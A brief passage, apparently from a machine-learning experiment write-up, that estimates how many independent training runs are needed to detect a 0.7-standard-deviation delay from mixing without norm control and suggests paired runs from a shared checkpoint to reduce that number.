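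The delay from mixing without norm control was 0.7 standard deviations. A study needs roughly 33 independent runs per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size in a two-sided test, and the mixing experiment had ten. Starting both versions of a run from the same checkpoint should reduce the number needed, because much of the variation between seeds arises before the intervention and affects both versions equally.
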